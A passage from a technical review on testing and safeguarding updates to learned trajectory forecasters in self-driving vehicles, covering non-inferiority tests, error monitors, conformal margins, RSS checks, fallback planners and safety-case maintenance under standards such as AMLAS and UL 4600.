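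A developer can use a non-inferiority test to decide whether to approve an update. Before testing, the developer chooses the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, and approves the update only if the whole 95% interval for the change lies above the negative of the margin. For Diffusion Planner with replay, the interval on 56 cases ran from −0.042 to +0.062, so the update would pass with a margin of 0.05 and fail with a margin of 0.03. A developer who tests too few cases gets a wide interval and can't approve the update. "No detectable change" is a poor threshold because it is easiest to meet with the fewest test cases.

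Small allowed losses can add up over successive releases. If each release may lose 0.03, five releases could lose 0.15 in total without any of them failing the test. Keeping an older release as a second reference prevents this.

Testing many candidates on one panel also raises the chance that one will look better by luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 candidates that are all equal to the deployed version, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking measurably better by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%, if the results are independent. The developer should therefore choose a candidate on one panel and confirm it on another that nobody has used for tuning. *ContinualDrive* lacks such a panel, because its test cases also informed the design of the experiment.

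These rules lead to a decision table:

| Test result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Open-loop error rises sharply in any group, including held-out ones | Reject, and look for the data responsible |
| The whole interval for the driving score lies below the allowed loss | Reject |
| The interval includes the allowed loss | Test more cases |
| The score passes, but the update causes a serious failure that the deployed version avoids | Hold until engineers have fixed it and repeated the tests |
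| The score passes, no serious new failure remains, and the absolute criteria are met | Approve for a staged release |

Developers should release the update in stages because no practical set of tests can rule out very rare failures. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring after deployment to check whether the vehicles meet the metrics on which the company based its approval. For an update, those metrics should include the results of the version it replaces, so that engineers can recognise a decline in performance on the road that did not appear in simulation.

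## Protecting the vehicle when a forecast is wrong

Testing will not catch every bad forecast, so the vehicle also needs protection while it drives. A monitor raises an alarm when traffic is unfamiliar or forecasts get worse. A safety margin allows for errors of the usual size, and an independent check rejects dangerous plans regardless of the forecast. Engineers tune many of these protections to the errors of one forecaster, so updating the forecaster can weaken a protection even if the protection itself has not changed.

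### Monitoring scenes and errors

A scene monitor compares what the vehicle observes with the forecaster's training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much, for example at a snow-covered junction. It can react before any forecast has failed. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) says that such detectors must catch both single odd inputs and gradual shifts in the data, and that they are only one part of monitoring an autonomous system.

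An update changes which scenes should count as unfamiliar. If the new forecaster has also been trained on data from a second city, a monitor that still uses only the first city's data will raise needless alarms in the second. Adding the new data to the monitor fixes this but doesn't help it detect forgetting, because the monitor will still classify scenes from the first city as familiar even if the forecaster now predicts them poorly.

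An error monitor can detect forgetting because it compares earlier forecasts with where agents went. Guo and Su (2025) present one for traffic in which forecasting alternates between easy and hard, in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*. They found that forecast errors in three driving datasets fall into a low-error mode and a high-error mode. In one drive, the mode switched even though the number of agents, their speeds and the look of the scene barely changed.

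Their monitor repeats three steps for each new error:

1. It estimates which mode is more likely to have produced the error.
2. It adds the evidence that something has changed to a running total for that mode.
3. It raises an alarm if the total reaches the mode's threshold, which it keeps adjusting to the spread of that mode's last 50 errors.

If *f* is the probability density of ordinary errors in the current mode and *g* is the density in unfamiliar traffic, the running total *S* after error *e*<sub>t</sub> is

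$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\right)$$

Suppose errors average 1 metre in ordinary traffic and 2 metres in unfamiliar traffic, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. For an error of *e* metres, the logarithm is then 4(*e* − 1.5), so a 1-metre error lowers the total by 2 and a 2-metre error raises it by 2. With a threshold of 6, three 2-metre errors in a row set off the alarm, but a single one does not.

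Guo and Su tested the monitor with two forecasters, GRIP++ and FQA. Its AUROC was 0.93 and 0.95, compared with 0.87 and 0.89 for a similar monitor with only one mode. In simulated error sequences where each mode tended to persist, the second mode cut the average delay before an alarm from 18.7 steps to 11.2. In these tests, the monitor used the distribution of errors in unfamiliar traffic, which an operator would rarely know. In a separate comparison, the delay rose from 8.2 steps to 12.4 when the monitor did not have that distribution.

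False alarms are a bigger obstacle. The false-alarm rate in that comparison was about 0.035 per step, which is one every 14 seconds at two steps a second. In the simulated sequences, false alarms were about 2,200 steps apart, or one every 19 minutes. Both rates are far too high for an alarm that stops the vehicle. The researchers created the unfamiliar traffic by altering recorded tracks to mislead the forecaster, so the monitor might do better or worse in real snow.

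*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) presents a newer method that needs no advance knowledge of unfamiliar traffic. It compares pairs of consecutive forecast errors, in blocks of 50, with the pattern in ordinary driving. On nuScenes, its AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.82 for the 2025 monitor. When set to catch 95% of unfamiliar cases, it wrongly flagged 31% of ordinary ones, while the 2025 monitor wrongly flagged 43%.

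Both monitors have to wait for the outcome of a forecast, often for several seconds, but a cut-in can cause a collision within one second. Error monitors can therefore protect against a lasting problem, such as snow or a type of junction that the forecaster no longer predicts well, but not against the first bad forecast.

### Why old thresholds misfire after an update

The example with a threshold of 6 shows what happens if engineers replace the forecaster and leave the monitor alone. The table uses a standard approximation and assumes that successive errors are independent:

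| Forecaster | Average error, ordinary traffic | Average error, unfamiliar traffic | Steps between false alarms | Steps to detect unfamiliar traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 1.0 m | 2.0 m | about 2,000 | 4 |
| Updated, less accurate | 1.4 m | 2.0 m | 33 | 4 |
| Updated, more accurate | 0.6 m | 1.4 m | about 500,000 | 33 |

The monitor raises false alarms about 60 times as often with the less accurate version. With the more accurate one, it takes eight times as long to detect that errors have more than doubled. That delay may be harmless if the planner still allows for errors of 2 metres, but not if engineers have reduced its margins to suit the more accurate forecaster.

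An adaptive threshold doesn't solve this problem. The spread of errors is the same in all three rows, so a threshold that follows the spread wouldn't move. The 2025 monitor keeps the densities *f* and *g* as engineers set them. If an update did change the spread, the threshold could move in an unhelpful direction, because it is inversely proportional to the variance. Doubling the standard deviation would eventually cut the threshold to a quarter, making false alarms more likely.

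Real forecasters' errors differ enough for this to matter. On the motorway dataset NGSIM, 5.9% of GRIP++'s errors belonged to the high-error mode, compared with 19.2% of FQA's. In their 2026 paper, Guo and Su warn that the variance of their test statistic may differ substantially between forecasters, and suggest dividing the statistic by its recent variance. GRIP++ and FQA have different designs, so two versions of one forecaster would probably differ less, but they may still not match.

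Before a release, engineers can run the new forecaster on recordings of ordinary traffic that it did not train on, refit the error distributions and reset the thresholds. If the monitor is itself a neural network, updating it risks catastrophic forgetting too. *Confidence‐driven weighted retraining for predicting safety‐critical failures in autonomous driving systems* describes such a monitor, which raised false alarms because some conditions were rare in its training data. The researchers had to design its retraining to limit forgetting.

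### A safety margin from 999 errors

Conformal prediction turns a forecaster's past errors into a safety margin. Engineers take 999 recorded cases that the forecaster did not train on, measure its error in each (three seconds ahead, for example) and sort the errors by size. An error in a new case of the same kind is equally likely to land in any of 1,000 positions: below the smallest, between two neighbours or above the largest. In 950 of those positions, it is no larger than the 950th smallest error, so

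$$P\left(e_{\text{new}}\le e_{(950)}\right)=\frac{950}{1{,}000}=0.95$$

With *n* errors ranked from smallest to largest and an allowed failure probability *δ*, the margin is the error with rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *δ*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this rule as the starting point for a planner. If the rank is 950 and the 950th smallest error is 2.4 metres, the planner adds 2.4 metres to the distance it keeps from the forecast position.

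The derivation works for any forecaster and any distribution of errors, but it requires the 999 old errors and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Errors from neighbouring frames of one drive are not exchangeable. When errors are roughly exchangeable, the method can correct a forecaster's own uncertainty estimates. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), conformal prediction brought the coverage of two motorway forecasters close to the 95% target.

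The 95% is an average over all possible sets of 999 cases, and the coverage from any one set can be lower. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) measured this on image classification, with 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target. Coverage averaged 90.1%, but only 54.7% of the calibration sets gave at least 90% coverage. To be 90% sure of at least 95% coverage, a developer would need to use roughly the 959th smallest of 999 errors instead of the 950th.

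An update invalidates the margin because the 999 errors came from the old forecaster. Engineers can quickly calculate a new margin by running the updated forecaster on the same recorded cases and sorting its errors. But if the update was trained on those cases, its errors on them will be unusually small, and the margin will be too small as well. An operator that usually trains on everything its fleet records therefore has to set calibration cases aside before training.

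Recorded cases also can't show how other drivers will respond to a new margin. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, address this by repeatedly calibrating the margin, driving with it and collecting new errors. They prove that the margin approaches a fixed value if each change leads to a smaller change at the next calibration. For example, if each change is half the previous one, a first increase of 1 metre is followed by increases of 0.5 metres, 0.25 metres and so on, for a total of 2 metres. In simulations with two or three agents, the method raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. This gives operators a reason to calibrate again on data from the first vehicles that run the new version.

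### How 95% coverage can hide 60% in merges

Suppose merges make up a tenth of all cases. Engineers recalibrate the margin for both the deployed and the updated forecaster, and the coverage in each group is as follows:

| Forecaster | Merges | All other cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 85% | 96.1% | 95% |
| Updated | 60% | 98.9% | 95% |

For the updated version, the overall figure is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 98.9% = 95%, but 40% of merging cars now end up outside the margin, up from 15% before. Recalibration brings the overall figure back to 95% however badly a forecaster handles merges, so the loss doesn't show up in that figure.

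*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* reports a similar gap in real data from nuScenes, where a margin calibrated for 90% coverage on straight driving covered only 66.9% of turning cases.

One remedy is to set a separate margin for merges, but this requires enough recorded merge errors. For 95% coverage, the margin is the 96th smallest error if 100 have been recorded, and the largest if only 19 have. With fewer than 19, the rule gives no finite margin. Separate margins therefore work for common manoeuvres but not for rare hazards. The vehicle also has to recognise that a merge is under way before it can apply the right margin.

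Engineers can instead widen the margin in advance for traffic that differs from the calibration data. Suppose they expect up to 2% of cases to change in any way and errors in the others to grow by at most 0.3 metres. A formula in the same paper then sets the margin at the 972nd smallest of the 999 errors plus 0.3 metres. Both allowances are guesses, and errors on a manoeuvre the updated forecaster has forgotten could easily exceed them. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the same general idea to motion planning.

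### Margins that adjust on the road

Adaptive conformal prediction widens the margin after errors that exceed it and narrows it after errors that don't. Dixit and colleagues keep a working failure probability *δ*<sub>t</sub> and update it at every step:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\gamma(\delta-m_t)$$

Here *δ* is the target, *γ* sets how fast *δ*<sub>t</sub> adjusts, and *m*<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.05 and *γ* = 0.01, one error above the margin lowers *δ*<sub>t</sub> from 0.05 to 0.0405. Among 999 errors, this moves the margin from the 950th smallest to the 960th. Each error within the margin raises *δ*<sub>t</sub> by 0.0005, so 19 of them cancel one error above it, which keeps the long-run share of errors above the margin at 5%.

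After an update, this rule would gradually correct a margin inherited from the old forecaster. It changes only the margin, so it avoids most of the risks of changing the forecaster's parameters inside the vehicle. But starting with a freshly calibrated margin is safer, because otherwise the vehicle drives with the wrong margin until it has measured enough errors, and it has to wait longer to measure errors in long forecasts.

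The guarantee is also limited to coverage averaged over time and to forecasts one step ahead. Over a minute at ten steps a second, the settings above guarantee average coverage of at least 94%. The margin could be too small for up to 36 of the 600 steps, or 3.6 seconds, and all of those steps could occur during the same merge. Dixit and colleagues tested the method on a drone avoiding a flying frisbee, so its value in traffic is still unclear.

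### Checks that do not use the forecast

A reachable set contains every position that another road user could physically reach by a given time. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² or brake at up to 8 m/s². After one second, it will have moved between 11 and 16.5 metres. Within three seconds, it could stop after 14 metres or travel as far as 58.5 metres, so its possible positions span about 44 metres of road.

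Before the vehicle follows a new plan, the software checks that it could still stop without entering any of these sets. If the check fails, the vehicle carries out the stop verified for the previous plan. The check doesn't use the learned forecaster, so a bad update can't weaken it unless engineers use forecasts to make the sets smaller. If the software assumed that any car in the next lane might swerve at any moment, the vehicle could hardly overtake, so engineers often assume that others will obey certain traffic rules.

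Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye introduced in 2017, builds such assumptions into formulas. For a vehicle following another, the minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

where *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and *ρ* is the rear vehicle's response time. The rear vehicle accelerates at no more than *a* during that time and then brakes at *b*<sub>r</sub> or harder, while the front vehicle brakes at no more than *b*<sub>f</sub>. If both travel at 25 metres per second, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b*<sub>r</sub> = 5 and *b*<sub>f</sub> = 8 m/s², the gap is 41 metres. If the rear vehicle can count on only 4 m/s², it needs 58 metres.

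RSS also defines a safe sideways distance, and the vehicle has to respond only when both distances are too small. Suppose a car 18 metres ahead in the next lane starts to cut in, as in the earlier example. Under RSS, the self-driving vehicle may keep its speed until the car comes too close sideways. If that happens more than 0.8 seconds after the cut-in begins, the vehicle hits the car even though it followed the rules. RSS would make the other driver responsible for the collision, but a good forecast could have prevented it.

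Such checks can supply a safe action as well as reject an unsafe one. *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an RSS-based checker that does this for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023) object that fixed sets and thresholds may suit only certain scenarios and can still fail unexpectedly. They add that a fixed set of safe actions can stop a learned policy from taking a better action outside it. Both objections are fair, but a rule that engineers can check by hand is still useful as a backup.

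### A simpler planner that takes over

Zhong Cao's group at Tsinghua University lets a learned driving policy act only where there is enough evidence that it will outperform a rule-based planner. In the first version, described in *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the learned policy intervened only when the rule-based planner seemed to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy was high.

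Zhou and colleagues put this into practice with ten neural networks, each trained on a different random selection of the driving data. Each network estimates how well the learned action and the rule-based action would turn out. The vehicle takes the learned action only if three conditions hold:

- The learned action has the higher average estimate.
- A large enough share of the ten networks prefers it.
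- The networks have trained often enough on both actions in similar situations.

Otherwise, the rule-based planner controls the vehicle. It predicts the other cars' motion with a simple model, such as constant speed in a straight line, compares seven candidate paths, and brakes if all of them would lead to a collision.

The team tested the system on left turns across traffic at a simulated T-junction without traffic lights, with 1,000 attempts for each stage of training. An attempt failed if the vehicle collided or got stuck for about five seconds. The learned policy alone did worse than the rule-based planner until about 120,000 training steps. The combined system did at least as well as the planner at every stage, and its success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8%.

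The rule-based planner therefore set a minimum level of performance, but that level was not very safe. A success rate of 67.2% means that about a third of attempts fail, and even the best version failed in about 52 of 1,000. The result also depends on the ten networks correctly judging where the learned policy is better. If they all lack the same kind of data, they can agree and still be wrong, although the third condition reduces this risk.

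In 2023, Cao and colleagues published a further version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to Xinhua's *Chinese scientists develop new method to guarantee self-driving safety*, they tested it in simulation and on roads, and performance kept improving as the cars collected more data. The group also used the technology in vehicles at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. Xinhua gives no success or collision rates, so the figures from the simulated T-junction are better evidence of how much the approach can help.

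An operator could introduce a new forecaster the same way, using its forecasts only where tests give high confidence that they lead to better driving and relying on the deployed forecaster everywhere else. None of these experiments tried that. Each later update would require new confidence estimates, because good results for version 5 at roundabouts are only weak evidence that version 6 will do well there.

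### Why forecast errors still matter

It is tempting to conclude that a bad update can do no worse than make the ride less comfortable. If the forecaster produces a dangerous plan once in 1,000 merges and an independent check misses one such plan in 100, only one merge in 100,000 goes wrong. That calculation assumes that the two fail independently. Suppose 5% of the dangerous plans arise because the tracker has lost the merging car. The check uses the same list of objects, so it misses all of those plans as well. The combined rate becomes

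$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times(0.05+0.95\times0.01)\approx\frac{1}{16{,}800}$$

which is about six times as high. Shared perception faults affect the other protections too. A car that the tracker never saw adds nothing to the 999 calibration errors, and an error monitor can't score a forecast for it. A separate check that uses radar directly, for example, would protect against some of these faults.

These protections also create risks. If a vehicle keeps a 41-metre gap on a busy motorway, other drivers tend to move into the gap, and the vehicle has to drop back again. Needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. Stopping in response to an alarm may be safe in a car park but is dangerous in a motorway lane. A sensible first response to a doubtful alarm is to slow down gently and widen the margin. Contingency planning can also reduce needless braking, but it protects only against paths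 that the forecast includes.

These layers can still prevent many collisions, and an operator should have them before it releases any update. But they can also hide a regression. Suppose the deployed version triggers the independent check twice in 10,000 simulated kilometres and the updated version triggers it six times. If neither version has a collision, comparing collision counts would miss the increase. Engineers should therefore compare the two versions with the check on and off, and treat a rise in interventions as a reason to hold the release.

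## Arguing that an updated module is still safe

Developers need more than good test results and working runtime protections to show that an updated forecaster is safe enough to release. They also have to explain, in a safety case, why the tests cover the dangerous situations and what protects the vehicle when a forecast is wrong. An update can undermine this explanation because much of the evidence comes from the model being replaced.

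### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A claim might be that the forecaster recognises cut-ins in time, and the evidence might be a test in which it was late for 3 of 1,000 cut-ins. The argument is the reasoning that this result is good enough and that the tested cut-ins resemble those the vehicle will meet. Developers split a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. Many draw the safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, assumptions and evidence.

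A safety case for a forecaster starts from a hazard to the whole vehicle. In the earlier cut-in example, the vehicle had 0.8 seconds to start braking. If planning and the brakes take 0.3 seconds, the forecaster has 0.5 seconds to recognise the cut-in.

The developer then works out how often the forecaster may be late. Suppose the vehicle meets one such cut-in every 1,000 kilometres, and the developer accepts at most one resulting collision in 10 million kilometres. Emergency braking prevents 99% of the collisions that a late forecast would otherwise cause. The largest acceptable share of late forecasts is

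$$q=\frac{1/10{,}000{,}000}{(1/1{,}000)\times 0.01}=0.01$$

So the forecaster must recognise at least 99% of these cut-ins within 0.5 seconds. If 3 forecasts are late in 1,000 independent test cases, the 95% upper limit on the true share of late forecasts is about 0.8%. This is below the 1% allowed, so the evidence supports the claim. A second requirement must limit how often the forecaster predicts cut-ins that don't happen.

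Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through a similar chain for a camera system that detects stop signs, starting from the number of missed signs acceptable per 1,000 miles. Their detector must find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of camera frames, report a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They then translate these requirements into a minimum score on one standard detection metric, and note that the developer has to show that a model with this score meets all three. Translating a forecaster's requirements into a limit on minADE would fail, because a forecast that predicts a cut-in dangerously late can still have a low average error.

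### What an update invalidates

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, divides the work into six stages, and each stage produces part of the safety case. The 2025 article is its current version. It says that the deployment stage applies to later updates as well as to the first release. For the cut-in example, the stages look like this:

| AMLAS stage | Evidence for the deployed version | After an update |
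|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Hazard analysis, braking tests | Keep, unless the vehicle, planner or operating area has changed |
| 2. Requirements | The calculation of the 1% limit | Check every number in it |
| 3. Data | Checks that recordings are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Keep label checks on old recordings, check the new ones, and assess the new mix |
| 4. Learning | Training log, proof that test cases were kept out of training | Produce again |
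| 5. Verification | 3 late forecasts in 1,000 cut-ins | Run all tests again |
| 6. Deployment | Tests on the vehicle's computer, results for emergency braking, monitors and margins | Run again, and reset thresholds and margins |

Suppose the updated forecaster is late for 6 of the same 1,000 cut-ins. The observed share, 0.6%, is still below the limit of 1%, but the 95% upper confidence bound rises to about 1.2%. The evidence no longer supports the claim, so the developer has to improve the forecaster or test more cases.

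An update can also change the requirement. The calculation assumed that emergency braking prevents 99% of collisions after a late forecast. If a larger share of the new version's late forecasts occur when the tracker has lost the other car, emergency braking will fail more often. If it prevents only 95%, the acceptable share of late forecasts falls from 1% to 0.2%, and even the old test result would not meet the requirement.

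Expanding to a new city can invalidate a test result even if nobody retrains the model. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) estimate reliability using the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Suppose a forecaster predicts 2% of motorcycle cut-ins and 0.2% of car cut-ins too late. If motorcycles' share of cut-ins rises from 5% in the old city to half in the new one, the overall rate of late predictions rises from 0.29% to 1.1%, which breaks the requirement. Dong and colleagues tested their method on classifiers, with case studies on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle, so it would need adapting to forecasts.

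Preparing a model for the vehicle's computer can also change its behaviour. In the stop-sign example, the on-board software stores the model's parameters at lower precision, so Paterson and colleagues repeat the verification on the vehicle's hardware. A developer who distils a large forecaster into a smaller one should likewise base the safety case on tests of the smaller model.

The stop-sign detector is an illustration rather than a deployed system. Other teams have applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system, a satellite-based wildfire alert and a tool that recommends treatment for sepsis. These applications show that developers can follow the process, but they provide little evidence that it prevents accidents. Paterson and colleagues list open questions that matter for updates, including how to monitor whether old verification evidence is still valid.

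### Finding the evidence that a change affects

A full safety case may contain hundreds of pieces of evidence, and an engineer checking them by hand could miss one. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) store the safety case in a database and tag each piece of evidence and each assumption with terms such as "braking distance" or "false positive". When something changes, a query finds the items with the relevant tags. Where possible, the team also writes each item as a formula that software can check.

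One of their formulas states that if the agent behind the vehicle keeps at least its own braking distance, it will not hit the vehicle when a false detection causes a needless stop. A developer could use the same formula for false cut-ins. The formula would still hold after an update that tripled the number of false cut-ins, but the update would also triple the number of times a driver following too closely might hit the vehicle. The developer therefore also needs a limit on how often false cut-ins occur.

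Cheng and colleagues distinguish three levels of repair:

- If all the evidence remains valid, engineers only update the stored values.
- If some evidence fails but could become valid again, they improve the model, for example with more data.
- If the argument no longer fits the system, people have to restructure it.

Most retraining would fall under the second level. Replacing a stand-alone forecaster with a network that also plans the vehicle's path would require a new structure, because a separate requirement on forecasts might no longer make sense. The team built a prototype for a driverless factory vehicle with camera-based emergency braking. They suggest repeating some tests even when the query finds nothing wrong, because an argument may have gaps.

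A query identifies the affected evidence, but someone still has to produce it again. Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, automate this step. They write the safety case as a program that specifies, for each claim, its inputs, the narrower claims it depends on and the tools that supply its evidence. If an input changes, the software reruns the parts that use it. It then reruns other parts only if they depend on a result that has changed.

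The team demonstrated this on an automated valet parking system, whose main requirement is that the car must not hit a pedestrian while moving. They found that a change to the system's requirements affected four claims directly and five indirectly. They did not trace the effects of a retrained object detector, and they left a complete safety case to future work. Engineers also have to write the program by hand, and the software doesn't check whether a test is strong enough to support its claim.

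For a retrained forecaster, automation would probably save labour rather than computing time. The model file is an input to almost every test, so most tests would have to run again. With automation, nobody can forget a test or accidentally leave an old result in place.

### Confining the effect to a few claims

Developers can also design the argument so that a new model affects as little of it as possible. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) presents a template called ISCaP for perception components such as object detectors. Its top claim is that the probability of a crash caused by perception errors is below a set limit. The template divides this limit among hazardous situations, then separates how often each situation arises from how often the component makes a dangerous series of errors. For example, a vehicle waiting to turn left might fail to detect an oncoming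 car for several frames.

The cut-in calculation can take a similar form:

$$\text{collision rate}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{1{,}000}}_{\text{cut-ins per km}}\times\underbrace{0.01}_{\text{share forecast late}}\times\underbrace{0.01}_{\text{share not prevented}}$$

Ideally, a new forecaster changes only the second factor. Salay and colleagues list this kind of stability as an advantage of their template. The template assumes that all other components work as designed.

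The three factors are harder to separate for a forecaster, because its forecasts influence how the vehicle drives. If an update makes the vehicle leave larger gaps, more drivers will cut in, and the first factor rises. The third factor can also change, as the emergency-braking example showed. The developer can still use the template to identify which three numbers to measure again, but measuring only one of them is not enough.

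### Arguing about the change itself

A safety case for a series of updates also has to cover how the developer makes changes. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing for the safety consultancy Adelard, provide templates for autonomous systems with learned components. The three main claims in their template for adaptation and change are that the agreed changes are adequate, that developers implement and deploy them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate. The second claim would be false if some vehicles received a new forecaster with the old monitor thresholds, even if the forecaster had passed every test.

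The templates also require developers to record defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. For example, the claim that the new version recognises cut-ins in time would be false if it missed cut-ins by motorcycles. If the test cases came from the same drives as the training data, the claim could still be true, but the evidence for it would be weaker. After an update, developers need to record new defeaters as well as new test results. A good first one is that performance may have dropped in merges without showing in the average, which the developer can address only with results for merges.

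### Updating the case from road data

Some assumptions in a safety case can become false between updates. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, propose monitoring them. If a safety case assumes that the system will encounter a certain kind of object once in ten hours, software can count the encounters and alert the developer when the rate changes. A sudden increase in emergency stops can also be a warning sign.

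In the cut-in example, the assumed rate was one per 1,000 kilometres, or 100 in 100,000 kilometres. If the fleet records 140 over that distance, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The acceptable share of late forecasts then falls to about 0.7%, but the original test showed only that the share was below about 0.8%. The safety case therefore no longer holds, even though the forecaster is unchanged and no collision has occurred.

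A safety case that engineers revise in response to such indicators is called a dynamic safety case. Paterson and colleagues cite Denney and Pai's work on autonomous taxiing, which links indicators to recovery actions. They also describe an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. Its use revealed that it could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the original analysis had missed. Counting known hazards would not have revealed this one, so someone also has to review unusual events and revise the hazard analysis.

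These indicators can show that a claim has become doubtful, but they are slow to confirm that an update is safe. If a fleet normally has one collision per 10 million kilometres, it could drive for months without one even after an update that doubled the risk. Late forecasts are much more frequent, so they are more informative.

### What the standards expect

AMLAS covers only the learned component, so Hawkins and colleagues advise using it together with standards for the whole system. One such standard is UL 4600, which applies to autonomous products. Bloomfield and colleagues describe it as outcome-based, meaning that it sets high-level objectives without prescribing exactly how to meet them. After an update, a developer following this approach would have to justify which old evidence still counts, rather than repeat a fixed list of tests.

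ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a forecaster works as designed but misses an unusual manoeuvre. According to Cheng and colleagues, the standard's appendix D treats safety engineering as a continuous process, so work on the safety case continues after release. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and Paterson and colleagues list it among the industry guidance that AMLAS has supported. None of these descriptions specifies how much evidence a developer must produce again after retraining. Whether an authority must approve the update is a separate legal question.

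### Proving a limit on the damage

Tests can examine a new version only after training. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, instead calculate in advance a region of parameter values within which any update will preserve a chosen level of performance on old data. If *T* is the region, *φ* measures failure and *δ* is the highest acceptable average, the condition is

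$$\text{for every }\theta'\in T:\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta',x,y)\big]\le\delta$$

The average is over the old data, with inputs *x* and correct answers *y*. The simplest region is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. After each training step, the software moves any parameter outside its limits back to the nearest limit. The guarantee therefore holds regardless of the new data or how the developer trains on them.

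For example, the small forecaster from the Kalman filter example predicts that a car will travel 2*w* metres in the next tenth of a second, where *w* is 1. If *w* may vary from 0.95 to 1.05, the forecast must lie between 1.9 and 2.1 metres. If the car travels 2.02 metres, the error is at most 0.12 metres for every allowed value of *w*. If training on a new city would raise *w* to 1.2, the software sets it to 1.05 instead. This keeps the error in the original case within 0.12 metres, but the forecaster may not learn the new city well.

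In a large network, the software carries such ranges through layer by layer. They tend to become much wider than the outputs that any single set of parameters could produce, so the box has to be small. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that this can effectively freeze the early layers of a deep network. In their tests on the image classifier ResNet18 and on text classifiers, they fine-tuned only the last layer. They also tested a small network on handwritten digits.

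The guarantee can severely limit accuracy on a new task. In one of their tests on digits, a model restricted to an ordinary certified box reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. When the researchers used some data from that task to choose which parameters could change, accuracy rose to 73%, although it varied widely between runs. An operator that already has recordings from a new city could use them in the same way.

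The number of test cases also limits what a developer can prove. For a failure measure between 0 and 1, one of the paper's formulas requires the measured average over *N* independent cases to satisfy

$$\hat\phi_N\le\delta-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

where 1 − *β* is the confidence. For a limit of 1% late forecasts and 95% confidence, *N* must be about 15,000, even if no parameter setting in the box produces a late forecast in any of them. A more exact calculation would need only about 300 in that ideal case, provided the developer had not used those cases to choose the box.

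Such a proof would cover the average on old traffic, which leaves several gaps:

- It promises nothing about the new city.
- Individual cases can go from pass to fail while the average stays within its limit. A developer can calculate separate boxes for merges and other known hazards and keep the parameters inside all of them, but that leaves less room for learning.
- The guarantee no longer applies if traffic in the old city changes.
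- A limit on forecast errors doesn't show how the planner will respond to the errors that remain.

Related methods have similar restrictions. *SafeAdapt* (2026) also confines parameters to a certified region, but it applies to policies trained by reinforcement learning, and its guarantee covers the original task. *InTAct* (2025) restricts the network's internal signals rather than its parameters, and keeps outputs stable while those signals stay within the preserved ranges. *Sample Compression for Self-Certified Continual Learning* (Comeau, Bazinet and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit on the expected loss after each task. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar, 2025) derives explicit limits on forgetting, but for networks with one hidden layer and artificial data.

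None of these works provides a proof for a motion forecaster. The most promising use may be a forecaster that adapts only its last layer on the road, because the bounds would be tightest for such a forecaster and engineers cannot test each new version.

### Can old evidence count for a new version?

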